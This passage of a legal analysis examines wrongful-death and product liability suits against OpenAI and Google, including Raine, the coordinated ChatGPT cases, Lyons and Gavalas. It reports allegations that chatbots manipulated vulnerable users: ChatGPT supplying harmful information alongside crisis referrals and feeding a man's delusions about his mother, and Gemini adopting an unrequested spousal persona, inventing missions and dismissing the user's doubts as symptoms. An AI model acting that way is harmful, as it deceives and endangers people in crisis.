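OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025 with an answer, which sets out a defendant's defences without asking the judge to end the case. It blamed Adam's death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The company pointed out that its terms of use prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information.

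OpenAI also disputed causation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports its further claim that he had described repeatedly reaching out to people in his life. OpenAI said in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the Raines had quoted selectively from his chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

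The Raines had already pleaded that Adam used ChatGPT in a reasonably foreseeable way. After OpenAI filed its answer, their lawyer told the press that Adam had used it just as the company had programmed it to act. The Raines have much the better argument on foreseeability. The consumer expectations test covers foreseeable use as well as intended use, so breaking the maker's rules doesn't by itself defeat a claim. A company that bans requests for self-harm advice, and runs software to detect them, has plainly foreseen that some users will make such requests. The Raines also quote Altman as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach".

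OpenAI could still argue that Adam got around its safeguards in ways it could not have predicted. The strength of that argument and the significance of the 100 referrals to help would both depend on the transcripts. The Raines say that referrals sometimes came with the information they object to, and that such messages gave a false impression of safety. OpenAI's count of referrals and the Raines' count of flagged messages could both be accurate, since neither shows what else ChatGPT wrote in the same replies.

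### How safety claims raise expectations

People's expectations of a product come partly from what its maker tells them. Florida's highest court gave this as a reason for keeping the consumer expectations test in its asbestos case, and the Raines make a similar point about ChatGPT. They say that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as a helpful, safe tool with built-in safeguards, so neither teenagers nor parents had reason to suspect the danger. To use this argument at trial, they would need to identify particular claims that OpenAI made before April 2025. Parents could not have relied on OpenAI's parental controls then, because the company introduced them only in September.

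The Raines and OpenAI have since disagreed about those controls. The Raines say that they are optional, do not verify anyone's age, and do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. The feature may have changed in the four months between the two statements.

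Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive business practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls with the words "Not so." A deceptive practices case is about whether a company misled the public, so Florida does not have to prove that ChatGPT is defective. But the same evidence could help a family with a product liability claim. A company that assures parents a feature protects their children will find it difficult to argue later that ordinary parents expected no such protection.

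On this reasoning, a company that openly admits that its safeguards weaken in long conversations may lower future users' expectations, and so make the consumer expectations test easier for its chatbot to pass. As in *Barker*, injured users could rely instead on the risk-benefit test, under which a frank warning does not make up for a bad design.

### The coordinated cases and Lyons

Raine is now part of a coordinated proceeding, in which one California judge hears similar cases from several counties. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026, and his order lists twelve cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases and blocked further challenges to the complaints until a judge took charge of the proceeding.

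That judge is Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court. In August 2026 he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The article names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The litigation has probably grown well beyond the original twelve cases, since OpenAI said in February that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, which it expected to join the proceeding. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June over the death of Alice Carrier, makes the same seven claims as Raine.

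No ruling on a demurrer had been reported in the coordinated proceeding by early December 2026. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. So no judge in the proceeding is known to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product, or whether the Raines' statement of what consumers expect is legally sufficient.

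A related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is in federal court in California. It concerns a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The mother's estate had already sued in state court, and its case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss *Lyons*, arguing that it largely duplicated the earlier suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

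In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he doubted the state proceeding would resolve everything in the case. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the risk that users would harm themselves and the risk that they would harm others. His ruling does not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

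## Gavalas v. Google: whether changing replies can show a defective design

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, about two months after he started using Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. Google argues that product liability does not suit something whose output changes from one conversation to the next. If accepted, this objection would protect any chatbot maker. No ruling on it had been reported by early December 2026.

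### The lawsuit and Google's account

This account comes from Joel Gavalas's allegations. Jonathan worked in his father's debt relief business and was going through a divorce. He first used Gemini for writing, shopping and travel plans. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Gemini's tone changed once he began talking to it through Gemini Live, the voice version. It took on a persona he had not asked for and addressed him as its husband. He came to believe it was conscious. On 29 September he went armed with knives to a storage site near Miami airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came, and he died three days later.

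Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini's alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026) lists claims for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. Joel also sued under California's unfair competition law. Because Jonathan lived in Florida, the parties may dispute which state's law governs the product claims.

Google's moderation software allegedly flagged Jonathan's account 38 times for sensitive queries, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. Joel alleges that Google never restricted the account and that nobody reviewed the conversations. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, was more cautious, saying it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's reviewers (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old who resisted*).

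Joel wants the court to order four changes to Gemini. It would shut down automatically when software flags self-harm, stop presenting itself as a user's soulmate, stop inventing stories about real places and targets, and pass crises to a human reviewer.

Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson said the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. The company also says Gemini told Jonathan it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Joel alleges that when his son asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, Gemini treated his doubt as a psychological symptom. As in Raine, the full transcripts would matter more than the excerpts either side selects.

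### Google's objection

Google moved to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports the related argument that Joel's design allegations are really about output, and that such claims have consistently failed because they raise "difficult" First Amendment questions. "Consistently" is too strong after Garcia, where Judge Conway let a product claim against a chatbot app proceed, though only over the app's design.

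Google is right that replies vary. A language model builds a reply in small pieces, each a word or part of one. At every step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and earlier messages also change the odds. An engineer can't point to the line of code behind a given sentence, the way Terri Soule's experts could point to a wheel bracket, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

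Google's best support is probably Judge Carolyn Kuhl's October 2023 ruling in the *Social Media Cases* in Los Angeles County Superior Court. Families had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, saying the apps had addicted their children. Judge Kuhl held that the platforms were not products under product liability law. She dismissed the strict liability claims and two negligence claims based on product liability, but allowed a general negligence claim against all the companies.

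One of Judge Kuhl's reasons was that product liability developed around uniform, mass-produced goods, whereas a platform is tailored to each user. The families had pleaded that everyone gets the same software and the same algorithm. She accepted this but thought it was not enough, because users did not all experience the platform the same way. She also thought the risk-benefit test would be hard to apply, since nobody had clearly defined what a social media site needs to do. Finally, she saw the companies' dealings with their users as a course of conduct, which negligence law is better suited to judge.

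The first reason applies even more strongly to a chatbot, which writes something new for each user. But a design defect has never required every user to have the same experience. Most people who operated a loader like Ray Barker's presumably never had it tip on a slope, but they all used a machine without outriggers. The users of one version of Gemini similarly share a model.

Judge Kuhl's last reason may be a bigger problem for Joel. She wrote that the features the families complained about were not "bugs" but part of the experience the companies had built, and that this pointed towards negligence. In his complaint, Joel says of Gemini's behaviour, "This was not a malfunction." That helps him argue that the design was dangerous, but it also fits her view that the company's conduct should be on trial.

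Google's two arguments are also in tension. In a 1988 case that Judge Kuhl discussed, the First Amendment barred a lawsuit over a song blamed for a suicide, partly because the music was distributed to the general public. The more Gemini tailors its replies to one person, the weaker the comparison to that case becomes.

### Judging a design by how often it fails

A loaded die also gives different results from throw to throw, but throwing it a few hundred times can show that it is loaded, even though nobody can tell which results the weight caused.

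Similarly, testers can give a chatbot the same difficult conversations many times and count the dangerous replies. The resulting rate describes the model rather than any one reply. If a second version gives dangerous replies much less often in the same conversations, that is evidence that a safer design was possible, even without an explanation of how the model arrived at a particular sentence.

The test would have to use the same version of Gemini that Jonathan used. He switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 August, and by late September his earlier conversations may have been influencing its replies. Joel's experts would therefore need that model, its settings and the full chat history, and Google controls access to most of these.

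Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini is designed not to suggest self-harm but that "AI models are not perfect". That makes a harmful reply sound like a manufacturing defect, such as the rare bottle that explodes, rather than a design defect. I doubt that a court would accept the comparison, because the same model produced both the bad reply and the good ones. A tendency to fail occasionally is better understood as part of the design.

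### OpenAI's figures under the risk-benefit test

OpenAI published rates of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It tested an older and a newer version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and software graded the replies against the company's own standards. The older version met them 77 per cent of the time and the newer one 91 per cent. In conversations involving delusions or mania, which are closer to Jonathan's, the rate rose from 27 to 92 per cent.

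The failure rates fell from 23 to 9 per cent for self-harm, and from 73 to 8 per cent for delusions and mania. Under the risk-benefit test, these figures are strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, because the newer version was a working product rather than an expert's proposal. They are much weaker evidence of how likely the harm was, since OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty and ordinary use would produce far fewer failures. They also come from a different company's model, so Google could argue that the same methods would not have worked as well on Gemini.

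The figures leave out the downside of refusing harmless requests, which matters most for the automatic shutdown Joel wants. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a shutdown caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly interrupted 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would stop 135 conversations with people at risk and about 1,000 with other people, such as novelists and nurses. A jury could still think this worthwhile, because an interrupted conversation is a small loss compared with a death. But to decide, the jury would need to know the real error rates and whether a shutdown helps the people at risk.

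If California law applies and Joel proves that the design caused his son's death, Google would have to supply the evidence that justifies its design. Under Florida law, the burden would be less favourable to Joel.

Google has since announced new hotline referrals in Gemini, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a defendant's later safety measures to prove a defect, though they may admit evidence of them if the defendant disputes that the change was feasible. The update may not help Joel much anyway, since Google says Gemini had already referred Jonathan to a hotline.

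### From a failure rate to one death

A lower failure rate does not prove that a safer design would have saved a particular person. If the rate falls from 23 to 9 per cent, the newer design avoids 14 of every 23 failures, or about 61 per cent. That is above the "more likely than not" standard a plaintiff usually has to meet in a civil case, but it measures how often the design avoids a dangerous reply, not how often it prevents a death. Applying the figure to a particular person also requires assuming that their conversations resembled the test, which is doubtful for someone who had spent weeks with one persona.

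A low rate of bad replies is also less reassuring when someone uses a chatbot for a long time. If each of ten equally difficult exchanges had an independent 9 per cent chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 per cent. With a 23 per cent chance per exchange, it would be about 93 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real exchanges are not independent. A chatbot that has adopted a delusional story tends to continue it.

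Joel would still have to connect the replies to his son's death, and testing a chatbot cannot settle that question. TIME reports that Jonathan was facing a criminal case, in which he had pleaded not guilty. Google may argue that the case and the divorce explain his distress. Joel's side says Jonathan had no documented history of mental illness.

### Bogard and the Los Angeles verdict

International Business Times UK reports that the court assigned the Gavalas case to Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi, who had already ruled on a similar question in *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025). Parents in that case said YouTube's and TikTok's tools for reporting harmful videos were defective because videos they reported stayed up. According to the law firm Dechert, Judge DeMarchi accepted that a reporting tool could be a defective product in some circumstances. She dismissed the claims because the parents were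 objecting to the companies' decisions about particular videos, not to how the tool worked. The parents amended their complaint, and Google and YouTube moved to dismiss it in July (*Defs' Motion to Dismiss FAC*, 2025).

Google can compare an objection to Gemini's replies with an objection to those decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the YouTube and TikTok tools only passed on reports, whereas Gemini produced the replies. The comparison fits the 38 flags better. If Google had a working review process and chose not to act, Joel's complaint looks like the one in *Bogard*. If Gemini had no way to pass a crisis to a person, he can point to a missing feature.

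Joel may not need to win this argument, because he also claims negligence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. The jury decided the case on negligence, not strict product liability, which Judge Kuhl had ruled out. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for the design of a service that adapts to each user, but it does not support the idea that an app is a product. The disadvantage of a negligence claim is that Joel would have to prove Google was careless.

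### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, gives social media companies a further defence. It prevents an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a defamatory comment, for example, the injured person can generally sue the user but not the website. Judge Kuhl held that the law did not bar the families' negligence claim. In February 2026, another California judge tentatively reached a similar conclusion about the state's case against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

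Whether section 230 covers a chatbot depends on who provides the information in its replies. The statute's definitions include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a chatbot maker could argue that a language model does this with text other people wrote, guided by the user's prompts. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot quotes or summarises a web page. It is weak for the replies in Gavalas, because no other person wrote them and Judge Kuhl, summarising the case law, said that a provider can be liable for its own speech.

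Even if section 230 applied, it would not affect every claim equally. Judge Kuhl cited a case in which a website could be liable for failing to warn a user about a danger it knew of, even though the harm also involved other people's content. Joel's failure-to-warn claim might survive for the same reason. His demand for automatic shutdowns would be more vulnerable, because some courts ask whether a legal duty would force a company to monitor third-party content.

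Google is also defending a case in Delaware over a chatbot's statements. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with claims that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had defamed him, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Starbuck alleges that the false statements continued after he wrote to Google's legal department, according to the opinion published by the Delaware Courts. Defamation law deals directly with the content of statements, so Starbuck does not have to show that Bard was a product or that its design was defective.
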